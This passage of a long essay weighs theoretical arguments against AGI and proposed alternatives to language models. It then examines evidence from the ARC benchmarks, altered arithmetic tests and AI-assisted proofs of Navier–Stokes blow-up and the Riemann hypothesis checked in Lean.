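Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, points out that the data changes halfway through the proof. Dr. Ingenia's method only has to learn from human behaviour, but the data in Perfect-vs-Chance can come from any source that a computer can sample quickly. One such source is a cryptographic hash function, which scrambles its input so that nobody can recover it from the output. A method that learns human behaviour may fail completely on such data, in which case the proof does not reach a contradiction.

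To rule this out, the proof has to assume a method that learns from *any* such data. No quick method can do that. Computer scientists have known since the 1980s that some easily computed functions are too hard to learn, but that doesn't show that human behaviour is one of them. Human behaviour has a lot of structure. For example, chess players make legal moves, and people writing English mostly produce grammatical sentences.

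The same proof would rule out things that machines already do. Guerzhoy notes that the mathematics doesn't change if we replace human behaviour with the labels in ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. The proof would then show that no machine can learn to classify those photographs, although neural networks have done so since 2012. It would even show that no machine can learn to tell bright pictures from dark ones.

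Language models are a more direct test, since van Rooij and colleagues extend their conclusion to single abilities such as language. Here the situation is a passage of text, and the behaviour is a next token that a person might write. A token picked at random from 50,000 would rarely make sense, while a current model's choice usually does. So models seem to meet Dr. Ingenia's very low standard for this kind of behaviour. Van Rooij and colleagues could answer that intractability shows up only as situations get longer, but models already choose sensible tokens for passages many thousands of tokens long.

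One idea for repairing the proof is that people can carry out almost any algorithm with pen and paper, so some human behaviour must be unlearnable. Guerzhoy replies that learning may become much easier if the data includes the intermediate steps, and that the problem may stop being interesting if the data leaves them out. For example, no machine could learn to predict messages that someone encrypts with a secret random key, but neither could another person. A repaired proof would also need a mathematical definition of humanlike behaviour, which nobody has, and it would have to allow for learning methods that happen to suit human behaviour, as some network designs suit photographs.

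Guerzhoy claims only that whether machines can learn human behaviour is still an open question. Even if the argument that they can't were repaired, it would apply only to imitating people, and a machine could do a job better than any person while behaving quite unlike one.

The forum post *10 quick takes about AGI* goes further and denies that complexity theory has any practical bearing on the limits of AI, because its results mostly concern exact and fully general solutions. The point about exactness does not apply to van Rooij and colleagues, who explicitly allow approximate solutions and methods that use chance, but they were mistaken to require full generality.

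### What evolution did

Evolution also gives reason to doubt the claim that nothing can make a human-level mind in a reasonable time. Guerzhoy (2026), in *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism*, argues that if producing creatures with human language is intractable, our existence means one of two things. Either the standard assumption behind the intractability results, that P (the problems a computer can solve quickly) differs from NP, is wrong, or something exponentially unlikely happened on Earth. He would sooner doubt the assumption. A simpler explanation is that the task wasn't intractable.

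This doesn't refute the theorem, since evolution didn't learn from samples of human behaviour. It also gives engineers less reason for optimism than it seems to, because evolution had billions of years and a whole planet, and complexity theorists count a method as tractable even if its running time grows as $n^{10}$.

Evolution produced intelligence without a model of it, so the lack of an adequate model isn't enough to stop a search from finding intelligence. This isn't a counterexample to Landgrebe and Smith's thesis, because evolution made brains, not programs. But they would have to show that lacking a model does stop a search among programs.

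### Gödel and the Chinese Room

In 1931 Kurt Gödel proved that if a consistent set of formal rules is rich enough for basic arithmetic and a computer can list its axioms, there is a true statement the rules can't prove. The philosopher John Lucas in 1961, and later the physicist Roger Penrose, argued that a human mathematician can see that this statement is true, so her mind can't be running those rules. *Mind, Mechanism, and Materialism* (2025), an essay on a philosophy blog, still counts this argument among the serious challenges to the idea that the mind is a computer.

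The forum post *Paradigms for computation* quotes Penrose's conclusion that mathematicians don't use "a knowably sound calculation procedure". Gödel's statement is true only if the rules are consistent, and nobody could check that for rules as complicated as a brain's would be. Mathematicians also make mistakes, so they may well be using a procedure that is fallible, or one that is sound but too complicated for them to verify. A machine could do the same. The post recounts that many intelligent people nonetheless concluded from Gödel's theorem that computers would never do certain things. The theorem doesn't support such predictions, because hardly any job requires proving the one statement that a particular system can't prove.

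In 1980, the philosopher John Searle used a thought experiment called the Chinese Room to argue that following a program isn't enough for understanding. A man who knows no Chinese sits in a room and uses a rulebook to answer written questions in Chinese so well that people outside think he is fluent. He is following a program, but he understands none of the Chinese. Philosophers still argue about Searle's conclusion. But the thought experiment assumes that the man's answers are as good as a fluent speaker's, so even if Searle is right, a machine could do all the work that people do without understanding it.

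It is easy to confuse the claim that a program can't understand with a claim about what it can do. Bui (2025), in *Foundations of Artificial Intelligence Frameworks*, argues that neural networks are insufficient for "genuine understanding" and that AGI therefore can't emerge from them at any scale. This follows only if AGI requires understanding, which definitions based on work or on learning new skills don't mention. Bui also outlines what a genuinely intelligent machine would need, so he isn't arguing against all programs. The computational linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued in 2020 that a model trained only on text can't learn meaning. They also predicted that completing "Three plus five equals" was beyond "any pure LM", their term for such a model. Guerzhoy suggests that GPT-3 refuted this prediction the same year. Their claim about meaning may still be true, but it turned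 out to be a poor guide to what a model could do.

### How much these arguments should move a forecast

The Chinese Room should have no effect on a forecast about performance, because Searle's argument allows for a program that performs perfectly. The argument from Gödel should have almost no effect. Van Rooij and colleagues prove that no quick method can learn everything, which is compatible with AGI arriving next year or never arriving.

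Landgrebe and Smith's argument deserves a little more credence, since it concerns what machines can do. It rules out AGI only if brains do something that no program can approximate well enough, and no other kind of program could do the same work. Suppose a forecaster gives the first condition a 10% chance, and the second a 20% chance if the first is true. The probability that no program can ever match people is then 2%. Someone who finds the argument more persuasive might put both figures at 30%, which gives 9%. These figures are judgements, but a much higher probability is hard to justify for an argument with this many gaps, even after allowing for mistakes in the objections to it.

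If the forecaster would otherwise give AGI a 50% chance by 2040, the first estimate lowers this to 49% and the second to about 46%. Landgrebe and Smith also make a more modest point, that nobody can guarantee how a trained system will behave once the world changes. This should probably affect her forecast more, because it gives her a reason to expect delays in any work where conditions keep changing and mistakes have serious consequences.

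Someone who defines AGI by understanding could reasonably give Searle's argument much more weight. But she would have to say what observation would show that AGI had arrived, since good performance wouldn't be enough under her definition.

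## Proposed alternatives and what they have demonstrated

Finding a fault in LLMs doesn't show that another design lacks it. Yann LeCun, Rich Sutton, François Chollet and Gary Marcus each favour an alternative, but each alternative is an untested hypothesis, like the claim that current methods will be enough. The alternatives should also be judged by what researchers have measured.

People often judge alternatives to text prediction less strictly than text prediction itself. *Shots on Goal*, one researcher's survey of twelve proposed paths to AGI, calls the text-prediction path "dead", largely because GPT-5's launch disappointed the researcher. Yet it also lists the Gödel machine, a program that would rewrite itself only after proving that the change is an improvement, and acknowledges that nobody has demonstrated one at scale.

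### World models that ignore the grass

In 2022, LeCun proposed the joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), which predicts a compressed description of a scene rather than its pixels. A model that predicts video pixel by pixel has to guess the position of every blade of grass in a field. LeCun thinks this is a mistake because most such details are unpredictable and unimportant. JEPA's description can leave out the grass and keep the path of a moving ball.

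Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025), in *V-JEPA 2*, built the best-known version at Meta, with LeCun as a co-author. They hid patches of clips from more than a million hours of internet video. A network called the encoder, $E$, turned the visible part $x$ into a long list of numbers, its representation. A second network, the predictor $P$, then guessed the representation of the hidden patches. Training reduced the loss

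$$L = \lVert P(E(x)) - \bar{E}(y) \rVert_1$$

where $y$ is the full clip and the double bars add up the absolute differences over the hidden patches. $\bar{E}$ is a copy of the encoder whose weights are a running average of the encoder's own.

The copy is there to keep the encoder from minimizing the loss by giving every clip the same representation. The predictor would then always be right, but the representations would carry no information about the clips. Researchers call this collapse, and *LeWorldModel* (2026) describes preventing it as one of the central challenges of the approach. That paper presents a JEPA with 15 million weights that trains on a single chip and plans up to 48 times faster than world models built on much larger networks.

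*From Generation to Simulation* (2026), a survey of world models, cites a study that gives the basic idea some independent support. The study examined what several video models had learned and found that training a model to predict, rather than to reconstruct the picture, is what makes its representations useful for choosing actions.

Watching video doesn't teach a model what a robot's commands do. So Assran and colleagues froze the encoder and trained a new predictor on under 62 hours of video of a robot arm, together with records of how the arm moved. To give the robot a task, they showed it a photograph of the desired result. The planner then looked for the actions $a$ whose predicted outcome $\hat{z}(a)$ came closest to the representation of that photograph, $z_g$:

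$$a^* = \arg\min_a \lVert \hat{z}(a) - z_g \rVert_1$$

It tried 800 random candidates, kept the best, sampled new ones near them, and repeated this ten times. The robot carried out the first action, took a new picture and planned again.

The team ran ten trials of each task in each of two laboratories that didn't appear in the training data. The robot picked up a cup and put it in the right place 80% of the time, and a box 65% of the time. Octo, a model that learns by imitating human operators, succeeded 15% and 10% of the time. Cosmos, which plans by generating video, never completed the task and took four minutes to choose each action, compared with 16 seconds for V-JEPA 2.

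This is a success, but the robot had a lot of help. For the pick-and-place task, the researchers supplied two intermediate photographs, one with the object in the gripper and one with it near its destination. They also tried several camera positions by hand until they found one that worked. When grasping the box was the whole task, the robot succeeded in only 25% of trials, even though moving a box also requires grasping it. The results evidently depend heavily on the set-up.

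Zholus, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *RoboJEPA*, removed the intermediate photographs. Their largest model, with 8 billion weights, grasped an object in 67% of trials and lifted it in 50%, but completed pick-and-place in only 27%. The objects and scoring differed from the 2025 tests, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but the gap suggests that the intermediate photographs had supplied much of the plan. A model called π0.5, which follows written instructions, reached 53% on pick-and-place and 0% on lifting. That comparison is also loose, because π0.5 received different instructions and training.

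The more important result in *RoboJEPA* is a scaling law. Zholus and colleagues trained models with 22 million to 8 billion weights on recordings from 12 kinds of robot, and fitted this formula for the prediction error:

$$L(C) = E + A\,C^{\,\alpha - \gamma \ln C}$$

Here $C$ is the computing power used in training, and $E$ is again the error that scale can't remove. They fitted the formula to models of up to 2 billion weights, and the fitted formula closely predicted the errors of the 4-billion and 8-billion-weight models. Abilities also appeared in a sensible order as computing power grew. The simulated robot first learned to reach for a point, then to move while holding something, then to go around an obstacle, and finally to push an object.

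JEPA now has the kind of evidence that made people take LLMs seriously, a trend that holds over several orders of magnitude. It also has the same problem of diminishing returns, but more acutely. With the published constants for real-robot recordings, the error floor $E$ is 0.218, and the error at the largest training budget works out at about 0.223, so more computing power would barely reduce it. Zholus and colleagues say the models are close to saturation on their current data and training. However, the floor fell when they trained the models to predict further ahead.

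### What AMI Labs has published

LeCun left Meta in November 2025 and started AMI Labs, which raised $1.03 billion in March 2026. LeMagIT's *Modèles monde* noted that the company had no product or research results at the time. The funding shows that investors believe in LeCun, not that JEPA works. AMI Labs' chief executive, Alexandre LeBrun, predicted that "in six months, every company will call itself a world model to raise funding," according to Financial Express' *AI godfather Yann LeCun’s AMI Labs raises $1 billion funding*.

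The meaning of "world model" is already broadening. World Labs' *Atlas* (2026) introduces a "world model" that generates images and video with a transformer, and the company expects it to keep improving with more computing power. If Atlas succeeds, it will be hard to count that as evidence against scaling.

AMI's most substantial result so far is *H-JEPA* (Zhang, Terver and colleagues, 2026), from October 2026. *H-JEPA* addresses a robot's need to find its own intermediate goals, a problem that the photographs had hidden. It stacks several JEPAs, each of which predicts further ahead than the one below, in its own coarser representation. The top level makes a rough plan, its first predicted state becomes the goal for the next level down, and the bottom level chooses the actual movements. The newsletter French Tech Journal's *AMI + JEPA* (2026) also credits AMI with RoboJEPA, but that paper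 lists its authors' employers as Meta and Canadian universities.

They tested this on a simulated four-legged robot that has to walk through a maze. A single-level model succeeded 18% of the time, while a three-level model succeeded 73% of the time and used less computing power for planning. The higher levels had dropped the position of the robot's legs and kept its position in the maze, which is the sort of abstraction LeCun hoped for. But adding a fourth level lowered success to 63%. The three-level model also did badly on a task where the robot pushes a block, probably because the recordings were too short to provide enough training examples. French Tech Journal suggests that the maze result, if it holds up, makes long-range planning a problem of architecture and not of data, but the block-pushing result suggests that it is still both.

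The higher levels discarded detail only in environments where some things change much faster than others, such as when legs move much faster than the body's location changes. Zhang and colleagues saw little of this in tasks that involve handling objects. They have tested their planner against recordings of real robot arms, but so far it has controlled only simulated robots. *WARP-JEPA* (2026), a follow-up, adds that the search for a plan often gets stuck on a poor one, and that a bad goal from the top level can misdirect every level below it.

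LeCun's main objections to LLMs also apply to his own design. Assran and colleagues report that prediction errors accumulate over long plans, as LeCun said they would in a system that writes one token at a time. The robot compensates by looking again after each action, much as a coding agent does by running its program. JEPA models also usually stop learning after training. *AdaJEPA* (Wang, Bounou and colleagues, 2026), another paper LeCun co-authored, warns that planning can fail when conditions change and proposes a version that keeps adapting during use.

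These results are far from AGI. In theory, a world model could predict the effects of actions outside the physical world, and Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* gives the example of launching a product in a new market. But every planner described here measures its distance from a picture of the goal, and nobody has shown what would replace the picture when the goal is a successful product launch.

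### Networks that stop learning

Sutton wants agents that learn throughout their lives from their own experience. He and his former student Khurram Javed founded Oak Lab in July 2026 to build them. The Decoder's *Turing Award winner Rich Sutton founds Oak Lab to build AI agents* quotes Sutton calling current deep learning "weak and inefficient". Oak Lab's long-term target is an agent with a trillion weights that learns on 20 watts, roughly the power a human brain uses.

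Sutton starts from what he and Javed call the big world hypothesis, which holds that the world is vastly more complicated than any agent or simulator. Whatever an agent knows is therefore an approximation that it has to keep correcting. For this reason they regard training on synthetic data as "a big mistake", according to Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*. In the design Sutton outlined in 2025, an agent picks out interesting features of its experience and sets itself the problem of bringing each one about. It learns a skill for each problem, then a model of what each skill does, and uses those models to plan.

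Nobody has built the whole design, but an experiment by Sutton's group shows why it might be needed. *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* (Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues, 2024) trained a standard network to tell two kinds of photograph apart, then another two, and so on through thousands of pairs. The network largely lost its ability to learn. Its accuracy on new pairs fell from 89% early on to 77% by the 2,000th, about what a network with no hidden layers achieves.

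Part of the cause is that some units end up giving an output of zero whatever the input. Gradient descent can't repair such a unit, because a small change to its weights has no effect on the loss. The remedy in the paper, *continual backpropagation*, keeps a running score of how useful each unit is:

$$u \leftarrow \beta u + (1 - \beta)\,|h| \sum_k |w_k|$$

where $h$ is the unit's current output, the $w_k$ are the weights on its outgoing connections, and $\beta$ sets how slowly the score changes. Every so often, the program replaces one of the lowest-scoring units with a fresh one. The new unit has random incoming weights, and its outgoing weights start at zero so that it doesn't disturb what the network already does. With this change, the network went on learning new pairs well over thousands of tasks. The method also helped a simulated walking robot when the researchers kept changing how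 slippery the floor was.

This is strong evidence that ordinary training can fail in a long sequence of tasks, and that a simple change can prevent the failure in small networks. Sequoia Capital, a venture capital firm that interviewed Sutton, reports his view that catastrophic forgetting is "totally curable" with the ideas behind continual backpropagation. The evidence is much weaker for that claim, because the photograph experiment measured how well the network learned each new pair, not whether it still remembered the old ones. Continual backpropagation could even make forgetting worse, since a unit that matters for an old task but is inactive during the current one gets a low score and may be replaced.

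*Shots on Goal* cites AlphaGo and AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing programs, as support for learning from reward. Both were major successes, and AlphaZero learned chess without any human games. But it practised in a perfect simulation of the game, and under Sutton's own hypothesis, an agent will never have a perfect simulation of the real world. Oak Lab still has to show that an agent with a network large enough to be useful can learn one thing after another in a messy environment and keep what it has learned.

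### Searching for programs

Chollet proposes having the machine write a small program for each new problem. Given a few examples of a puzzle, the system searches for a program that turns every example input into the right output, then runs it on the new input. Programs suit his definition of AGI because a correct one can work on cases quite unlike the examples, and because a system can save useful pieces for later. DreamCoder, a 2021 research system, saved such pieces by alternating between solving tasks and adding reusable functions to its library.

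Searching for a program runs into the same exponential growth that early AI programs faced. A library of 100 functions allows $10^{20}$ ten-step programs. If a neural network could narrow the choice to five likely functions at each step, only about 10 million would remain. In 2025, Chollet and Mike Knoop founded a company called Ndea to develop program search guided by neural networks.

Other groups produced the measured results that bear on the idea, and these results can be read in two ways. In 2020 the winner of a competition on Chollet's first set of ARC puzzles solved about 20% of the hidden puzzles by searching through hand-written functions. GPT-3 solved none when asked directly. In 2024 Ryan Greenblatt had GPT-4o write about 8,000 programs for each puzzle and select those that fitted the examples. He reached 50% on a public set, while GPT-4o without the search solved around 5% of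 ARC's puzzles. This is good evidence for program search, but a language model wrote the programs. In December 2024 OpenAI's o3, a language model trained to reason, scored 76% on a partly secret set. Chollet suggested that o3 was in effect searching through programs written in ordinary language. If he is right, current methods already include a form of his alternative.

Puzzles also suit this approach because a program can be checked against the examples and the input is already a grid of colours. *Shots on Goal* lists turning raw perception into symbols among the unsolved difficulties. A shop manager's working day, by contrast, has no example outputs to check a program against, and nobody knows what functions the library for it would contain.

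### AlphaGeometry and who gets the credit

In *The Next Decade in AI* (2020), Marcus argued for hybrid, or *neurosymbolic*, systems, which combine neural networks with explicit knowledge and rules of reasoning. He wanted them to have a large store of knowledge and internal models of the situation at hand. The paper proposes a research agenda but doesn't present a system, so the evidence for it has to come from systems other people built.

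His best example is AlphaGeometry, which Trinh, Wu and colleagues at Google DeepMind and New York University described in *Solving olympiad geometry without human demonstrations* (2024). A geometry proof often needs an extra point or line that isn't in the original figure. AlphaGeometry uses a small language model to suggest one, and a program with explicit rules then deduces everything that follows. If the proof is still incomplete, the language model suggests another. The researchers generated 100 million training examples by drawing random figures and working out what was true of them.

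AlphaGeometry solved 25 of 30 olympiad problems, about as many as an average gold medallist. The rule-based program solved 14 on its own, and 18 when people wrote rules of thumb for adding points and lines. GPT-4 solved none on its own. The rules alone therefore solved more than half as many problems as the full system, but it needed learned suggestions to reach the level of a gold medallist.

AlphaProof, from the same company, is even more open to both readings. It learns by reinforcement learning to write proofs in Lean, a formal language in which a computer can check every step. In 2024 it solved three of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and a newer version of AlphaGeometry solved a fourth, for a combined silver-medal score. People had to translate the problems into Lean first, and AlphaProof took up to three days to solve the hardest. Marcus saw the result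 as support for hybrids. But a year later Google's Gemini reached the gold-medal standard in ordinary language, within the contest's time limit and without a formal checker, so a hybrid turned out not to be necessary to reach that level.

Much of the remaining argument is about labels, since a language model with a code interpreter is already a hybrid by Marcus's standards. For AGI, the important question is whether explicit rules help in areas where nobody can write the rules down. Geometry has precise rules, but the expert systems of the 1980s failed largely because they lacked them.

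| | Mechanism | Best demonstration | Missing step |
|---|---|---|---|
| World models (LeCun) | Predict a compressed description of what an action will cause, then search for actions that reach the goal | 80% success at moving a cup with intermediate photographs; simulated maze success up from 18% to 73% | Planning towards goals that no picture can show |
| Learning from experience (Sutton) | Keep learning during use, and replace units that have stopped being useful | Small networks that still learn well after thousands of tasks | Keeping old skills while learning new ones, in a large network |
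| Program search (Chollet) | Write and test a program for each new problem, guided by a network | 50% on a public set of ARC puzzles, with GPT-4o proposing the programs | Problems without exact examples or a ready library of functions |
| Neurosymbolic systems (Marcus) | Combine learned guesses with explicit rules | 25 of 30 olympiad geometry problems | Areas where nobody can state the rules |

### What a fair comparison would look like

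Supporters of these programmes can fairly reply that LLMs have had far more money and computing power. RoboJEPA's largest training run took $9.5 \times 10^{22}$ arithmetic operations. DeepMind's Chinchilla took about $5.9 \times 10^{23}$, or six times as many, by the usual estimate of six operations per weight per token, and leading language models have since used far more. A robot model's inability to write software is therefore weak evidence against the approach behind it.

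But the same reply can be made for every idea that hasn't been tried on a large scale, including the bad ones. We need to know how quickly each method improves as computing power, $C$, increases. Suppose that, at some small budget, an established method has an error of 0.1 and a new method has an error of 0.2. If the established method's error falls as $C^{-0.05}$ and the new method's as $C^{-0.10}$, the new method catches up after about a millionfold increase in computing power. If the new method's error falls as $C^{-0.15}$, about a thousandfold increase is enough. A comparison at one size can't distinguish these cases, so a fair comparison has to cover several sizes and report how quickly each method's error falls.

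A comparison should also hold everything else as equal as possible. Zhang and colleagues did this well when they tested whether each level of their hierarchy needs its own representation. They compared H-JEPA with a rival that differed only in that respect and used the same code, data and training settings. H-JEPA's success in the maze was nearly twice the rival's. Comparing a video model with a language model is harder, because they can't learn from the same data. One solution is to give the developers of each model the same total computing power, including what they use for tuning, and let them choose their own data. Both models would then attempt unseen tasks chosen by someone else, with the same tools and the same hours of practice.

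Lack of money is becoming a weaker excuse, at least for LeCun. If a modern chip performs $4 \times 10^{14}$ useful operations a second and rents for $2 to $3 an hour, a training run the size of Chinchilla's costs about $1 million, which AMI Labs can easily afford. For robot models, data is scarcer than money. RoboJEPA's recordings include only about 6,700 hours in which the model is given the robot's actions, roughly equal to fourteen months of a person's waking life.

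Sutton's central claim would be cheaper to test. A laboratory could train two small language models on a long series of subjects, one with continual backpropagation and one without, spending the same amount on each. It could then measure how fast each model learns the latest subject and how much it remembers of the first.

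## Do current systems solve problems unlike those they were trained on?

Gary Marcus expects neural networks to fail on problems that differ in kind from their training data, while supporters of current methods expect them to get better at such problems. Outsiders can seldom check who is right because they don't know what a model was trained on. Test designers can get around this by inventing new problems and keeping them secret. Researchers can also give a model an unsolved problem, since its training data can't contain the solution.

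### The ARC puzzles

François Chollet published the first set of ARC puzzles in 2019. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver must find the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. In one puzzle, some of the green lines on the grid form closed loops, and the rule is to fill the inside of every loop with yellow. Chollet predicted that a system that relied on memorised patterns would fail however much data it had, because the hidden puzzles use rules that are new to it.

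The results fitted Chollet's prediction for five years, until OpenAI's o3 scored 76% in December 2024. He accepted that o3 could adapt to new tasks in a way that earlier GPT models couldn't. He didn't consider it AGI, since it still failed some very easy puzzles, and he thought it might score below 30% on the next version of the test. He proposed that AGI will have arrived when nobody can devise tasks that are easy for ordinary people but hard for AI.

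The next version, ARC-AGI-2, came out in March 2025. In one of its puzzles, a key at the top of the grid shows shapes with different numbers of holes, each in its own colour, and the solver has to colour the shapes below by their number of holes. For every puzzle, at least two of ARC Prize's human testers solved it within two attempts. Chollet was right about o3, which scored 3%.

ARC-AGI-3 replaced the puzzles with games in March 2026. In one game, the player moves a block around a map, and certain squares change a symbol at the edge of the screen. The level ends only when the player reaches the exit with the matching symbol. Nobody tells the player these rules. The score depends on how many moves the player needs compared with human players.

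| Test | Early score | Later score |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | 0% (GPT-3, 2020) | 76% (o3, December 2024) |
| ARC-AGI-2 | 3% (o3, May 2025) | 92.5% (July 2026) |
| ARC-AGI-3 | 0.5% (March 2026) | 62.7% or 99.9%, depending on the harness (GPT-6 Astra, September 2026) |

The leading models scored poorly on each new version at first. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.5% on ARC-AGI-3 when it had solved more than two-thirds of ARC-AGI-2, so its skill at puzzles hardly carried over to games. Critics can fairly cite these low scores as evidence for their view. But current methods went on to do well on every version, and they took less time with each one. They needed about five years for the first, about 16 months for the second and less than six months for the third.

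Practice on similar problems probably explains some of the recovery. In late 2025 ARC Prize noticed that a Gemini model used the benchmark's colour numbering in its reasoning, although the prompt had not mentioned it. The model had evidently seen many ARC puzzles. It still had to find the rule of each hidden puzzle, but the type of puzzle was familiar. The first scores after a benchmark's release are therefore the best guide to how models handle problems unlike those they were trained on, since later scores reflect how quickly developers can make such problems familiar.

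The two figures for Astra come from the same model on the same day, so the 37-point gap must come from the harness, the software around the model. ARC Prize's standard harness is the same for every company's models, so 62.7% is the right figure for comparing Astra with other models. The other harness used OpenAI's own features for deciding which parts of a long record the model keeps in view. A player who learns what a symbol does on move 20 still needs to know it on move 300, so good record-keeping can determine whether the player finishes the game.

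Current methods include the software around the model, so the 99.9% score is fair evidence that they can solve these games. It is weaker evidence that they can solve unfamiliar problems in general, because engineers may have to work out again what information the model needs to keep available for the next kind of problem. ARC Prize doesn't claim that Astra is AGI. By Chollet's criterion, that depends on whether he can still invent tasks that are easy for people but hard for the best models, as he has done twice since 2019.

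### Altered school arithmetic

For *GSM-Symbolic* (October 2024), Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues at Apple took 100 problems from GSM8K, a popular set of school arithmetic questions, and turned each into a template whose names and numbers could change. They made 50 versions from each template and tested about 25 models on them. A model that understands a problem should be able to solve it whether Sophie has 31 toy blocks or 47.

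Many models did slightly worse on the new versions. Google's small Gemma 2 model dropped from 87% to 79%, while GPT-4o stayed at 95%. The models did much worse when the researchers added an irrelevant remark to the problems. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The answer is 190, but some models subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185. With such remarks, GPT-4o fell to 63% and the worst model lost 65 percentage points. Mirzadeh and colleagues suggested that the models were imitating reasoning from their training data rather than reasoning themselves.

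The evidence from the changed numbers was weak. On 100 questions, a model that is right 95% of the time has a standard deviation of

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.95 \times 0.05}{100}} \approx 2.2 \text{ percentage points}$$

so it will often score anywhere from 91% to 99% by luck. Desi Ivanova, a machine-learning researcher at Oxford, and two colleagues pointed out that most of the drops were about this size. They also noticed that the templates used larger numbers than the original problems, which makes the arithmetic harder.

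The kiwi result was stronger, since luck can't explain a loss of 30 points. But Mirzadeh and colleagues didn't give the altered problems to people, and plenty of schoolchildren would subtract the small kiwis too, assuming that a teacher mentions them for a reason. The weakness was already shrinking in 2024. OpenAI's o1-preview, released four months after GPT-4o and trained to reason before answering, lost about half as much. *GSM-Symbolic* showed that the models of its time were easy to distract, but not that later models would be too.

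### The Navier–Stokes equations

Unsolved mathematics is a harder test, because nobody can have trained a model on the answer. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for each of seven problems. One is to determine whether a smooth flow must stay smooth under the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, or whether the equations can break down. In September 2026 OpenAI announced that an internal model had proved that they can break down.

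Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic had been working in the same area and, according to Quanta Magazine, had already found a proof that a singularity can form in the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without friction. Buckmaster said that OpenAI had reached its answer by the route he and Alpöge were following with help from Claude and OpenAI's Codex. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Him Solve Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), OpenAI acknowledged that it took up the problem after hearing that rivals were close. Some people accuse the company of using unpublished work that mathematicians had shared with its AI tools, which it strongly denies.

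The dispute matters here because finding a route to a solution and following one are different abilities. If OpenAI's model found the route itself, it did something mathematicians had failed to do for generations. Following a route from Buckmaster and Alpöge would still have taken great technical skill, but much less originality. Even by OpenAI's account, the company knew that a solution was probably within reach, which is a valuable hint. The effort also cost $15 million and used 10,000 AI systems, according to a report by *The Guardian* cited in Business Today.

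Such disputes have changed how mathematicians publish. Many now write their proofs in Lean, the formal language that AlphaProof used. A post on the blog Computational Complexity (2026) describes people using Lean to time-stamp their claim to a theorem before they have written an explanation of it.

### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859, is the most famous of the Clay problems. It concerns the zeta function, which for suitable numbers $s$ is

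$$\zeta(s) = 1 + \frac{1}{2^s} + \frac{1}{3^s} + \frac{1}{4^s} + \cdots$$

Mathematicians extend this function to nearly all complex numbers. The extended function equals zero at $-2, -4, -6$ and so on, and at infinitely many other points. Riemann hypothesized that all of those other points have real part $\frac{1}{2}$. According to *The Riemann Hypothesis and Prime Numbers* (2026), an online database lists more than 103 billion of them, all with real part $\frac{1}{2}$. That is persuasive, but one exception further out would make the hypothesis false.

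The position of these zeros determines how regularly the prime numbers are spread. Let $\pi(x)$ be the number of primes up to $x$, and $\mathrm{li}(x)$ the standard estimate of that number. If the hypothesis is true, then

$$|\pi(x) - \mathrm{li}(x)| < \frac{\sqrt{x}\,\ln x}{25.1} \quad \text{for every } x \ge 2657$$

For example, there are 78,498 primes up to a million. The estimate is about 78,628, so it is off by 130, well within the permitted 550.

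In August 2026 Anthropic asked an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis. Claude failed but produced a new result on a related problem. Scientific American wrote that the hypothesis itself was "no closer to being solved than it was a week ago", and Anthropic didn't expect Claude's methods to lead to a proof. Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) reported that AI proved a weaker version in October and that human experts worked through the argument.

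On 20 November Alpöge announced that he and Claude had found a full proof of the Riemann hypothesis. He had worked on it with an internal version of the model from 6 October to 16 November, according to MeteoWeb's *L'ipotesi di Riemann spiegata agli esseri umani* (2026). By his own account, he found two ideas that worked together in a simpler setting and guided Claude to the setting where they might prove the hypothesis. Claude then made technical advances beyond his command of the mathematics. Steven Strogatz, a mathematician at Cornell, compared the pair to "a very skillful jockey riding a really fast horse", in a news report that Off the Kuff's *Has the Riemann Hypothesis been solved?* reprints.

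So the proof isn't an example of a machine solving the problem alone. Nobody outside Anthropic can tell how far Claude would have got with a less expert partner, or how much computing power it used. Alpöge's account of his own part is generous to Claude, and his employer went public the day before the announcement. These are reasons to be cautious about the story of the discovery, but not about the proof, which other people have checked.

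### What the Lean check establishes

Claimed proofs of the Riemann hypothesis appear every year, and almost all are wrong (Maier, *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). Referees can need months to find the mistake. Alpöge released about 17 million lines of Lean and no paper. A day later, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the Lean and Mathlib communities declared "full confidence" that the proof is correct. The Lean FRO, the non-profit that develops Lean, and the Mathlib Initiative, which supports Lean's mathematics library, endorsed the statement.

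Lean contains a small program called the kernel, which accepts a step only if it follows from the axioms and earlier steps. This check doesn't depend on how Claude found the step or how confidently the step is explained. But the kernel will also accept a valid proof of the wrong theorem, so the reviewers had to make sure that the theorem in Alpöge's files was the Riemann hypothesis and not something easier that looked like it.

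Loeffler and Stoll had written a formal statement of the hypothesis for the Mathlib library more than a year earlier (*Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, 2025), and experts had vetted it. Two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matched this statement exactly. Dozens of people also compiled the files and obtained the same raw proof.

The kernel could have a bug, so the reviewers ran the raw proof through several other checkers, written by different people in different programming languages. Two of these checkers come with formal proofs that they can't accept a false theorem, provided ordinary set theory is consistent. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) describes the records of Andrew Sutherland of MIT, who found that the main results use only Lean's standard axioms. His records also cover the generalised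 hypothesis for a wider family of functions.

A rival attempt shows how much difference this makes. Alessandro Masullo, an independent mathematician in Rome, had worked on a proof for almost 12 years without using AI. His draft of more than 900 pages became public on the same day as Alpöge's files. Brian Conrad, who had supervised Masullo's doctorate, called it credible and without major gaps. Within hours, other readers using AI models to look for mistakes reported problems. Masullo said the draft wasn't fit for submission. It may still be right, but mathematicians will have to read it to find out.

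### What mathematicians have still to confirm

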